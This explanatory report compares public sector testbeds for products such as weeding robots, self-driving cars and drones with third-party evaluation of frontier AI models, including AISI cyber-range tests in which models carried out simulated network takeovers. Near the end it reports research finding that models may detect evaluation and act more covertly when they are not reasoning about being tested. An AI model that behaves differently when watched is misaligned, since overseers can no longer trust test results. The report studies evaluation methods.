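# What sector-specific public testbeds can and cannot teach third-party evaluators of general-purpose AI models

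## What is a sector testbed, and what does an evaluator of a general-purpose model do?

A testbed is a site, a laboratory or a computing environment with the equipment to test a class of products under known conditions. A sector testbed serves one field of use, such as farming, medicine or road transport. Governments pay for many of them. The European Union, for instance, co-funds networks of testbeds for AI and robotics products, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs).

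Evaluating general-purpose models is a newer and less settled job than running a sector testbed. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Developers test these models themselves, and so do third-party evaluators, which are neither the developer nor a customer. These include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and private organizations, such as the non-profit METR. They judge a model that has no fixed use, usually with limited access to it, and some of the harms they look for have never occurred. Sector testbeds have firmer methods, so these evaluators may be able to learn from them.

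### Test sites, sequestered data and sandboxes

At a physical test site, such as a field, a hospital ward or a closed road, the actual product operates while staff control some of the conditions and record the rest. Some sites first test the product in an artificial setting. In *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies*, the EU's farming network agrifoodTEF lists a test bench that imitates maize, wheat or beans with weeds among them, where a machine's accuracy can be tested before it is used in a real field.

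A computing testbed consists of data and computers, and the product it tests is software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them on sequestered test data, which the developers never see, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). The secrecy matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

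A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and need not have a physical site. A regulator supervises the trial of a product, often with temporary guidance or relief from rules, and the company learns how the product performs and what the law will require. In programming, a sandbox is an isolated environment where software can run without affecting live systems.

### Models, systems and access

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), likens the model to an engine and the AI system to the complete product around it. The system adds instructions, documents to search, tools and filters. A weakness in the model can cause a different fault in the system. For example, a model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot with the same weakness may invent a refund policy, or pay out the wrong refund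 if it has the power to act. A weeding robot is a system in this sense because it combines a camera, an image-recognition model and a blade.

What an outsider can do with a model depends first on access. Someone who has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run and alter it. API access is much more limited. The tester sends inputs to the developer's servers and receives outputs.

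A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester puts in. A bare language model only turns one text into another. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that the model can run a command on a computer, read the output and try again. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. The computing budget also affects the score. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models at different budgets and found that performance rose log-linearly, meaning that each multiplication of the budget by the same factor brought roughly the same gain, with no sign of a plateau. A score therefore describes a model together with a scaffold and a budget, and a tester who skimps on either will underestimate what the model can do.

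### A weeding robot in a field

agrifoodTEF's *Testing of weeding performance* describes a field trial in Austria that a company can order for its AI-guided weeding robot. Staff record the soil and the weather, count crops and weeds, let the robot work, and count again. The customer can choose the crop, the number of repetitions and the site, which may be its own land. Trials run from April to June, in exceptional cases to August, and bad weather can delay them. The customer receives a report on the number and coverage of weeds and crops before and after weeding.

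Crop damage is therefore the difference between two counts, and counting plants is harder than it sounds. *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) explains how the French metrology institute LNE and the agricultural research institute INRAE did it in the ROSE Challenge, a four-year contest between four teams. The organisers sowed weeds among maize and beans at 27 seeds per metre of row, assigned the plots at random and kept a reference plot that they weeded with chemicals. Two trained people counted the plants independently, and a third resolved the discrepancy if their totals differed by more than 10%. The organisers used the counts to calculate the percentage of weeds destroyed and the percentage of crop plants preserved. They also tested weeding separately from plant detection. In one trial, coloured discs marked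 every plant so that a poor camera would not lower the score of a good blade. In another, the robot had to find the plants unaided.

In the Austrian case, the manufacturer requests the test. agrifoodTEF's offer includes no pass mark and no approval that depends on the result, so the manufacturer sets its own requirement. The result mostly informs design decisions. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of Automatic Machines and Agricultural Robots* presents a similar service as a way for customers to refine their hardware. ROSE had a public purpose, since French ministries launched it under a plan to halve pesticide use, but it too compared the teams without setting a fixed pass mark.

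A farmer might also use the numbers to choose a machine, with some caution. Future Farming's *test weeding robots capable of removing majority of weeds* reports a field test in which one robot removed 47.1% of the weeds on average and the other 64.2%, and neither damaged the crop. But the second robot's individual results ranged from 33.3% to 81.4%, and the difference between the two robots was not statistically significant.

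### A frontier model on a simulated network

In April 2026 AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. Part of the test used a cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain of attack. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results for a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

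There is no specification for how well a model should be able to attack a company. AISI has tracked these capabilities since 2023 and built the task itself. Anthropic also had an interest in outside testing. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports the developer's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model to external groups, including government organisations, and had used their results in its risk assessment.

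The word "pass" fits badly here, because a model that completes a full takeover has succeeded at the task but also showed a dangerous capability. AISI concluded only that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it has access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

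Anthropic then decided to release the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. It gave its own findings as the reason, above all the model's ability to discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and added that its safety policy had not required the restriction. AISI's outside test was one input among several, and no score on its range would have determined the release by itself.

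In the newest case, AISI used a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's score at 12 out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what the models can do, not what the public versions will agree to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, had already reported the company's own evaluations of whether the model reaches the level of cyber capability it calls "Critical". The visible response to AISI's result was a public warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *A major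 step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice applied even to organisations that may never use the models, which would be unlikely after a field trial of a weeder.

### Two traditions of testing

The two cases come from different professional cultures. *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), comments to NIST from a group led from Wichita State University, describes four such schools. Two of them, benchmark makers and a school that borrows methods from cognitive psychology, matter less here.

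Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the established school. It comes from engineering in general, and its main aim is to certify systems using metrology, the science of measurement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place NIST, the European TEFs and LNE in this school. ROSE, with its trained counters and reference plot, is a good example of it.

The "evals" school grew out of cybersecurity. Its practitioners attack or stress a frontier model to find dangerous abilities that nobody planned for. Besides the large developers, the comments name METR and Apollo Research, another private evaluator, as examples. Some of the school's studies measure uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model than without it, while a cyber range measures the model working alone. The comments also describe this school as the closest to AI developers and the furthest from TEVV practice.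 Being close to developers helps evaluators get access, which developers control, but it also creates a risk of capture, in which a tester's judgement comes to favour those who fund it, supply it or submit to its tests.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the two schools misunderstood each other, with people at the same meeting using "evals" and "evaluations" to mean different things, and they asked NIST to draw up common definitions. The division still describes two ways of thinking, but it has become less clear now that AISI, a government body, practises evals and NIST runs blind tests of AI models.

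### Four yardsticks

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on evaluation standards for the EU, proposes four qualities that a test of a general-purpose model should have. They are based partly on the standards of other sectors and apply fairly easily to a weeding trial.

Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test setting and does not stem from faults in the method. ROSE's double counts support it. The threats are harder to see in tests of language models. Paskov and colleagues cite evidence that rewording a question can change the score substantially, and that one well-known benchmark gave noisy results over ten runs even when the wording stayed the same. Ordinary mistakes happen too. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the model a head start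 on Zero Energy.

External validity is how well a test result represents behaviour outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. Its developer, Meta, tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users who remove the safeguards through further training, which is cheap. The test may have been sound on its own terms and still have been weak evidence about the risk.

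The paper defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions. Metrologists use the word only for agreement between different teams in different places, and use "repeatability" when the same team repeats a test with the same equipment. Both are difficult to achieve when a test involves living things. In 2020 the pandemic delayed ROSE from early summer to October, and the change in weather made the results harder to interpret. LNE notes in *L'évaluation des robots à base d'IA, accélérateur de la filière robotique* that virtual tests, such as those on recorded images, are easier to run under reproducible conditions. Software tests can still be hard to reproduce because a model can change while keeping the same name. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version.

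Portability is how easily different organisations can run and check a test on different hardware. AISI's Inspect software and METR's Task Standard, a common format for test tasks, both aim for this. The European contest that grew out of ROSE did the equivalent for farming by adding a second field, at Cornaredo in Italy, to try the protocol on different soil.

### How often, or at all?

The methods differ because testers and evaluators are trying to answer different questions. Testers usually use a testbed to find out how often a product fails at a stated task. They can do this because the product has an operating domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, such as particular crops, row spacing and season. They can sample from that domain, count failures and calculate a failure rate.

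A frontier evaluator often asks whether a model can do something at all. For example, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether models can find and exploit a way into a carefully designed network by themselves. But an evaluator may also ask what a model would do, which is often a question about rates. Paskov and colleagues make this distinction between capability, which is how a model could behave, and alignment, which is how it would behave.

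The two questions need different evidence. One clean run of a weeding robot proves very little, whereas one genuine takeover of a network shows that the model can do it under those conditions. A failure is more informative about the robot than about the model. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, all of ten attempts will fail with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Ten failures are therefore little reassurance against an attacker who can make a hundred attempts. More attempts shrink this error, but they don't correct for weak elicitation, which can hide an ability however often the tester repeats the run. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems. The institute warned against reading this as weakness in industrial settings, since the model had got stuck in the office part of the network.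 The newer version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

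## What do Europe's AI testing facilities do, and what have they shown?

The Austrian weeding trial is one of several hundred services that companies can order from the TEFs. The TEFs are four networks, each serving one sector: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for cities, including energy and transport. All four started in January 2023 with five years of funding. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the European Commission puts the total at more than €220 million. Half of the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for putting digital technology to use. The Commission says the other half comes from national and regional governments, other EU funds and the members' own resources.

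### Sites and readiness levels

A TEF is a consortium, and the Commission wanted it to build on existing test sites. In its answers to applicants, which appear in Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, the Commission said that a main site, or node, would receive roughly €5 million from the EU over the life of the project and the same amount from national sources. Smaller sites called satellites, such as testing farms, would add other test conditions. The grant covers equipment, software and staff, but not buildings. The networks now have sites in 16 member states, and a separate EU project, CoordinaTEF, coordinates them and runs a joint helpdesk.

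The TEFs accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a nine-level scale that runs from a basic scientific principle to a system in everyday use. At level 6 a prototype works in a setting that resembles the intended one, at level 7 it works in the intended setting, and at level 8 the finished system has passed its tests. For a weeding robot, that could mean a prototype on a trial plot, then on a working farm, then the final version just before sale. The TEFs mainly serve makers, so a farm that wants to try a robot before buying it would go to a different EU network, the European Digital Innovation Hubs.

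The readiness scale assumes that a product has an intended setting, so a medical chatbot can be at level 7, but the general-purpose model inside it has no level of its own. The European Commission (2026) takes the same approach in its work programme for 2025–27, under which existing facilities will also validate generative AI applications.

### From enquiry to report

A small company with software that marks suspected tumours on scans, for example, can open an account with TEF-Health and choose from more than 360 services. TEF-Health offers a fast track and a subsidised route, and matches the company with a provider, such as a hospital or a test laboratory. Once the provider accepts the request, the two negotiate and sign a contract directly with each other.

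The price depends on the size of the client. Charité explains that each node keeps a price list, and that prices differ between countries because costs do. Large companies pay the list price. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) pay less or nothing, because EU state-aid rules require the TEFs to pass their public subsidy on to them. An SME that paid €2,000 for a service listed at €10,000 would receive €8,000 in state aid and a certificate from the provider for that amount. Clients normally pay for their own travel. Eligibility for the discount needs checking before the purchase. LNE, which coordinates the French partners in three of the TEFs, gives it only to private, active start-ups and SMEs in the EU with an AI prototype, robot or drone that is aiming for levels 6 to 8.

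The next step is the test plan, which agrifoodTEF (2025) promises to adapt to the client's needs. The Commission also hoped that end users, such as farmers, would help choose the scenarios and measurements. LNE's list shows that "test" can cover simulations, virtual reality, physical trials, runs on a database of examples, cybersecurity checks, and help with writing the evaluation plan.

The tumour software would naturally be tested on a set of scans with known diagnoses. The farming equivalent is agrifoodTEF's *Real-World AI Model Testing for Agricultural Applications*, in which staff run a client's model in the field, often with a drone, and compare its predictions with manual measurements. The service includes an optional feedback loop. Tests on the French bench for weeding machines take two to four weeks, and agrifoodTEF says a manufacturer can use them to compare versions of a machine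 at different stages of development.

At the end, the client receives and keeps the results, along with any intellectual property it brought to the test or created there. TEF-Health does not pass on the client's data without consent. The client and the provider each fill in an evaluation form, and the Commission and the national funders receive periodic summaries of the services.

The report does not authorise a company to sell its product. The Commission told applicants that TEFs should not replace certification bodies, and it welcomed expertise in ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, but did not require it. In practice, the line between testing and certification is less clear. LNE includes the certification of AI processes among its subsidised services, and it advertises that TEF services can lead to CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product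 meets EU rules.

### A spraying robot and a document review

Plant nurseries must keep the borders of their beds free of weeds. Irrigation lines make mowing there impossible, so workers spray herbicide by hand three or four times a season. Exobotic Technologies, a Belgian company, developed a robot to do the spraying and had it tested at ILVO, the Flemish agricultural research institute. According to agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries*, the tests covered battery capacity, powertrain efficiency and sprayer performance, which ILVO examined in an accredited laboratory. They also covered satellite navigation, where the goal was centimetre accuracy. The first machine went to a customer in Sweden at the end of 2025 and was due to work there from March to October 2026.

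Without the robot, a nursery with 13 kilometres of borders needs two people for a week per treatment, or six to eight working weeks a season. agrifoodTEF expects the robot to save up to eight weeks, which is the entire manual workload at four treatments. That upper estimate leaves no time for filling the tank, supervising the machine or repairing it. agrifoodTEF's published account gives no measured positioning error, share of weeds hit or breakdown rate, though ILVO may well have measured some of these. ILVO also gave Exobotic engineering support on the vehicle and the sprayer, so it was partly testing a machine it had helped to improve.

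The second case was a document review. Median Technologies, a French company with about 250 employees, uses AI on medical images to improve the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. It wanted to check the quality of its AI and prepare for the EU's AI Act. LNE read the documents that describe how Median develops and evaluates its systems, including the risk analysis and the evaluation plan, and identified where information was missing. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025), which uses this case as its worked example of what a TEF client gains, reports that the review helped the company towards certification.

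LNE's review could not show how many tumours the software finds or misses. It was still worth buying, because a poor evaluation plan would make any later accuracy figure hard to trust. Such a review needs no access to the product, so a third-party evaluator could review a developer's safety tests in the same way, even without the model's weights, as long as the developer handed over the documents.

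Other success stories tend to mix testing with development and publicity. agrifoodTEF introduces an Austrian trial of Optronia's weed sensors by saying they can reduce chemical use by up to 90%, which is a maximum, not an average. In Poland, the soil-mapping company QZ Solutions received benchmark data to make its models more accurate. agrifoodTEF's *Agriflight*, about a drone company that worked with ILVO, lists new business from demonstration events among the results. All of this may be useful to the companies, but little of it is a test result like those from the double-counted plots in the ROSE Challenge.

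### A slow start and a first count

The Commission held workshops on the TEFs in 2020 and 2021 and planned to call for bids in February 2022, almost a year before the projects began. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, found that EU-funded AI infrastructure had been slow to start and named testing facilities as an example. The auditors also criticised the Commission for lacking a proper system to monitor how its AI investments perform.

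The criticism of the slow start is now dated. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the audit officially covered the period up to 2022, before the TEFs had opened, so it is evidence of a late launch but not of the tests' quality. The European Commission (2024) replied that the facilities had been fully operational as of March 2024 and that their full benefits would follow soon.

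The disagreement about monitoring matters more here. The auditors asked for AI-specific performance targets across the EU budget. The Commission refused, saying that the technology changes too fast and that more reporting would burden grant recipients. It added that the law behind the Digital Europe Programme already has three AI indicators, covering investment in the test facilities, their use, and the resulting uptake of AI. At the end of 2024, the indicators were as follows:

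| Indicator | Target | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money co-invested in TEFs | €180 million by 2027 | €189.7 million |
| Users | 1,600 by 2030, a target that also covers data spaces and software libraries | 311 TEF users, of which 53 were SMEs |
| Organisations that decide to integrate AI | 100 cases by 2030 | No data yet |

The only target the TEFs had already met measures money going in. The number of users is more informative, but a "user" may have ordered anything from a document review to a season of field trials. Only about one in six users was an SME, although the discounts are meant for SMEs.

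These figures are almost two years old, and the TEFs have done more since. In October 2025 the networks met in Milan for their annual event, xTEF. *xTEF* (Taisch, Cimati and colleagues, 2025) describes the meeting as the halfway mark of the projects. FBK Magazine's *X-TEF* (2025) reports that Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the Italian research foundation that coordinates agrifoodTEF, had by then started services for Italian SMEs in areas including yield forecasting, precision spraying and robot benchmarking. Several clients spoke in Milan about how the services had helped them. This is a real change from 2024, although the account comes from an organisation that runs the services.

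The external evaluation, *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness. Its case study on infrastructure, which includes the TEFs, relied on desk research, examples from the providers' websites and interviews with the providers. The evaluation concludes that the programme's first phase rightly concentrated on building infrastructure and that the next one must get more people to use it, and it recommends incentives for SMEs and public bodies. The Commission used this study for its own evaluation, so the two reports should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

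### Helping clients and predicting performance

Some clients have clearly received help. LNE told Median which information was missing, and Exobotic had its sprayer examined in a laboratory that few small companies could afford to build. It is much less clear how typical these clients are, or whether they would have managed without a TEF. The European Commission acknowledges that it has no systematic data on the benefits to TEF users. It attributes the lack of such data across the whole programme to data-protection rules and to grant recipients having no formal obligation to track end users.

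There appears to be no published evidence that a good result at a TEF predicts good performance or safety in use. To produce it, someone would have to keep the test results, follow the same products after sale and compare the two, for enough products to include some that failed. The official indicators cannot replace such a study. A hospital's decision to use an AI product would count as uptake even if the product later worked badly. Clients fill in the evaluation forms when the service closes, which is too early to know how the product will perform in use.

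Exobotic's robot would make a good first case. ILVO tested it before delivery, and the Swedish customer, a nursery, planned to use it for a full season. If the nursery has logged the robot's working hours, refills and missed strips, ILVO could compare the log with the forecast of eight weeks. This would show whether such follow-up is practical, though one robot would not be enough to validate the test method.

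Counting plants before and after weeding, or comparing a model's predictions with measurements taken by hand, is a sound way to establish what a product did on the day of the test. But the TEFs have not yet published anything about the external validity of their tests, a subject frontier evaluators often hope to learn about from older fields.

### Why failures stay private

The TEFs exist to bring products to market. CoordinaTEF's *Europe's AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* describes the gap as companies' need to show that their AI works, complies with EU rules and delivers value under real conditions. Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* says clients can fine-tune their products and demonstrate that those products are ready for the market.

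A failed test still serves this purpose, because the manufacturer learns about a fault before its customers do. Many products at levels 6 to 8 are not yet on sale, so publishing the failure would embarrass the company and protect almost nobody. Secrecy probably also attracts companies that would otherwise test only in-house, or not at all.

But the public sees a biased sample of results. Clients have much more reason to publicise good results than bad ones, and the TEFs need success stories to show their funders. The published stories would look much the same whether 5% or 50% of products failed their tests. The field test in Future Farming was more useful to buyers because the magazine named the machines and printed even the worst result, a robot that removed only 30.8% of the weeds. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme for cars, also publishes poor ratings.

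The TEFs could publish total test results without naming clients. Their digests for funders already count the services provided, and could also report how many products met the requirement the client set before the test and by how much the others missed it. Farmers and hospitals would learn more from even a rough failure rate than from another success story. Some services have so few clients that a competitor might guess who had failed, so the totals would have to cover a whole sector or several years.

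The argument for secrecy is weaker for frontier models, because people who never buy the product may bear the risk. A confidential report on GPT-6.2 Astra, like those the TEFs produce, would have informed OpenAI but not the organisations that Britain's cyber security centre later warned.

### After 2027

Free services end with the current projects. The Commission required every consortium to provide a business plan for after EU funding ends, and it would like any later profit to be reinvested in the facilities. According to TEF-Health's 2026 slides, the network is to continue past 2027. Participants at the Milan meeting saw a need to coordinate European and national funds to keep the TEFs going, which suggests that few expected fees to be enough. Long-term sustainability was again on the agenda for the fourth xTEF, which CoordinaTEF's *xTEF "From Testing to Market"* announced for 18 November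 2026 in Brussels.

SMEs that came for a free or heavily discounted test may not return at the list price. If the TEFs turn to larger companies instead, they will depend more on the clients whose products they judge, and those clients will probably want confidentiality too. If governments keep paying, the next grants could require the TEFs to publish anonymous failure rates and to check on a sample of products a year after sale.

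## What does passing on a test site tell us about use elsewhere?

The TEFs have not followed their clients' products after sale, but there is a longer record for vehicles and drones. The first federal drone test sites in the United States opened in 2014, and self-driving taxis have since covered more than 220 million miles on public roads without a human driver. Their developers and regulators had to work out how well a good test result predicts performance on an ordinary street.

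### The operating domain and the closed track

A self-driving car's operating domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, in rain but not in snow. Testers use this list to decide which conditions to sample, and the operator uses it to decide when and where the car may not drive. Having no test results for snow does no harm as long as the operator keeps the car off the road when it snows.

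In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the domain into situations with numbers they can vary. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van at different distances from the car. At 25 miles per hour, a car that reacts within half a second and brakes hard needs roughly 15 metres to stop. The most useful runs put the pedestrian near that distance, where a small delay in the software can cause a collision. Engineers would learn little from runs at 60 metres, because the car would stop in time in nearly all of them.

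Mcity, a public-private partnership led by the University of Michigan, has developed a test of this kind for closed tracks. Mcity (2020) calls it the ABC Test, after its three parts. Accelerated evaluation concentrates on the most common risky situations, behaviour competence covers a wide range of situations, and corner cases push the car towards the limits of its operating domain. Mcity wanted companies to use the test before they drove on public roads. The United States required no independent safety check at that stage, but Singapore requires a self-driving vehicle to pass an assessment at CETRAN, a test centre with its own closed circuit, before it can begin trials on public roads.

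The University Record, the University of Michigan's news outlet, describes track testing as one of three methods, alongside simulation and on-road evaluation. Simulation can run thousands of versions of the pedestrian scene overnight, but it only approximates the car's cameras and tyres. Engineers can repeat some of those runs on the track with a real car to check the simulator's predictions. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to include in the tests.

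### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose a product fails in a fraction *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so the tester solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, provided that the trials are representative of real use.

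*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before we could say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The table shows this result and the results of applying the same formula to the report's figures for injuries and crashes.

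| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 26 days |

Test driving can therefore produce useful evidence about injuries fairly quickly, but not about deaths. The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, which is harder than showing that it lies below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would lower the minimum to about 64 million miles.

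Kalra and Paddock argued that driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would mean the car was already in wide use.

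Scenario testing partly solves this problem. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles. To show by ordinary driving that these cut-ins cause fewer than one crash per 10 million miles, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without such a crash. On a track, it would need only 3,000 crash-free runs of the cut-in, because fewer than one crash per 1,000 cut-ins works out to fewer than one per 10 million miles. But this works only if the company knows how often cut-ins happen on the road and the staged ones resemble them. The calculated risk also leaves out any situation the company didn't think to include, even one that causes many deaths.

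### What developers did instead

In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (2017), Kalra told Congress that a road test like the one for a driving licence could show basic skills but could not assess safety. Nobody had a proven, practical way to establish safety before widespread use. Kalra suggested a staged release, in which regulators would first exempt a small number of vehicles from the usual design standards and raise the limit once those vehicles had shown they were safe.

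Waymo, whose published driverless mileage is the largest discussed here, also expanded in stages. Waymo (2023) combined reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance with data from its first million miles without a human driver. Those miles included two collisions of the kind people typically report to the police. The company also conducts a formal safety review before deployment. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including minor ones, so it can track them after release.

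Waymo's driving record is now large. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes where it would have expected 50. The human benchmark comes from police records, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and lists the report numbers so that others can repeat the work. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistent results across locations strengthened the conclusions.

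Waymo's main tables combine deaths with serious injuries, so the data are still not enough to answer RAND's question about deaths. At more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet should have passed the 275-million-mile threshold around July 2026, but that threshold applies only if those miles included no deaths.

Atlanta is a useful test of whether good performance carries over to a new city. In 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. This means little by itself, since a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time. Crashes that set off an airbag are more common, so they are more informative. Waymo's rates imply one such crash in Atlanta, compared with about 16 for human drivers, a statistically significant difference.

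Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury ranged only from 0.57 to 0.93 per million miles across all five cities, while the human benchmark varied much more, from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. This is good evidence that the driving system's performance carries over from one of these cities to another, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in the countryside or a snowstorm. As Quartz (2026) notes, the cars drove only on pre-mapped urban roads, and according to Waymo none of its cities at the time had significant snow.

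### What 14,917 drone flights taught the regulator

The US drone test sites were supposed to help the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as well as manufacturers. The FAA wanted data from the sites to help it decide how drones could share the sky with other aircraft. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined whether this had worked.

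Seven drone test sites logged 14,917 flights between April 2015 and December 2018. The FAA's database recorded details of each flight, including its duration, any accident, and whether it involved complex operations such as flying beyond the operator's sight. The agency had used data from the sites directly in only a few cases. One was a noise standard, for which the data came from a separate research project rather than the flight log. The FAA had no plan for analysing the log. It could, for example, have compared accidents and lost radio links with the time of day and the type of drone to find out which flights were riskiest.

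The design of the programme made this harder. The FAA could choose only the research it paid for, and it could not demand private customers' data beyond what the sites' permits and agreements required. The log was also an unusual sample, made up mostly of flights that customers wanted to make under one type of permit. After August 2016 many small drones could fly without individual approval, and the number of logged flights fell from 6,008 in 2016 to 2,788 in 2018. Even with good analysis, it would have been hard to use these flights to estimate an accident rate for, say, parcel delivery.

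The sites were more useful for narrow questions. An insurance company worked with the Virginia site for over a year to show that it could safely inspect damaged homes with small drones. The work included dozens of experiments, some on what happens when a drone suddenly loses power above a house. In November 2018 the FAA allowed the company to fly drones over people and beyond the operator's sight, but only for insurance inspections in sparsely populated communities. The tests informed a specific decision, and the permission matched what they had covered.

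The FAA responded to the audit by issuing an analysis plan in September 2020 and improving its public information, and GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented. However, a plan does not show that the data later changed a rule. There are now nine test sites, two of which joined in 2026, according to the FAA's *UAS Test Site Program*. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found in February that operators still needed a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond their line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule for routine flights of this kind was still under review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. Disputes over right of way between drones and crewed aircraft have complicated the rule, so the delay does not prove that the test flights were useless.

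### Five assumptions that cars meet better than models

Evaluators can infer a failure rate in use from failure-free trials only if the domain is bounded, the trials are representative and independent, the product is stable, and people can recognise failures. If a general-purpose model has no restrictions on its use, the domain is not bounded and the trials are not representative. The other three conditions hold only in part, though careful testers can improve them.

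A car company can test in a bounded domain by counting miles on a known set of streets. There is no equivalent list of what people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and it is unclear whether one trial should be a question, a conversation or a week of work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that real tasks often have vague objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure. Most assessments also examine a model in isolation, although it may work with other models and with people. A developer can sample from past use, but users may later connect the model to tools that did not exist at the time of the test.

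Leaked test questions make a test easier than real use. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which researchers observed more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. A low rate of misconduct in a recognisable test may therefore understate misconduct in real use. Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

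Malicious users will try many requests and keep the one that works, whereas pedestrians don't search for the one angle at which a car's camera fails. A random sample of ordinary requests would therefore give a poor estimate of how likely a malicious user is to succeed.

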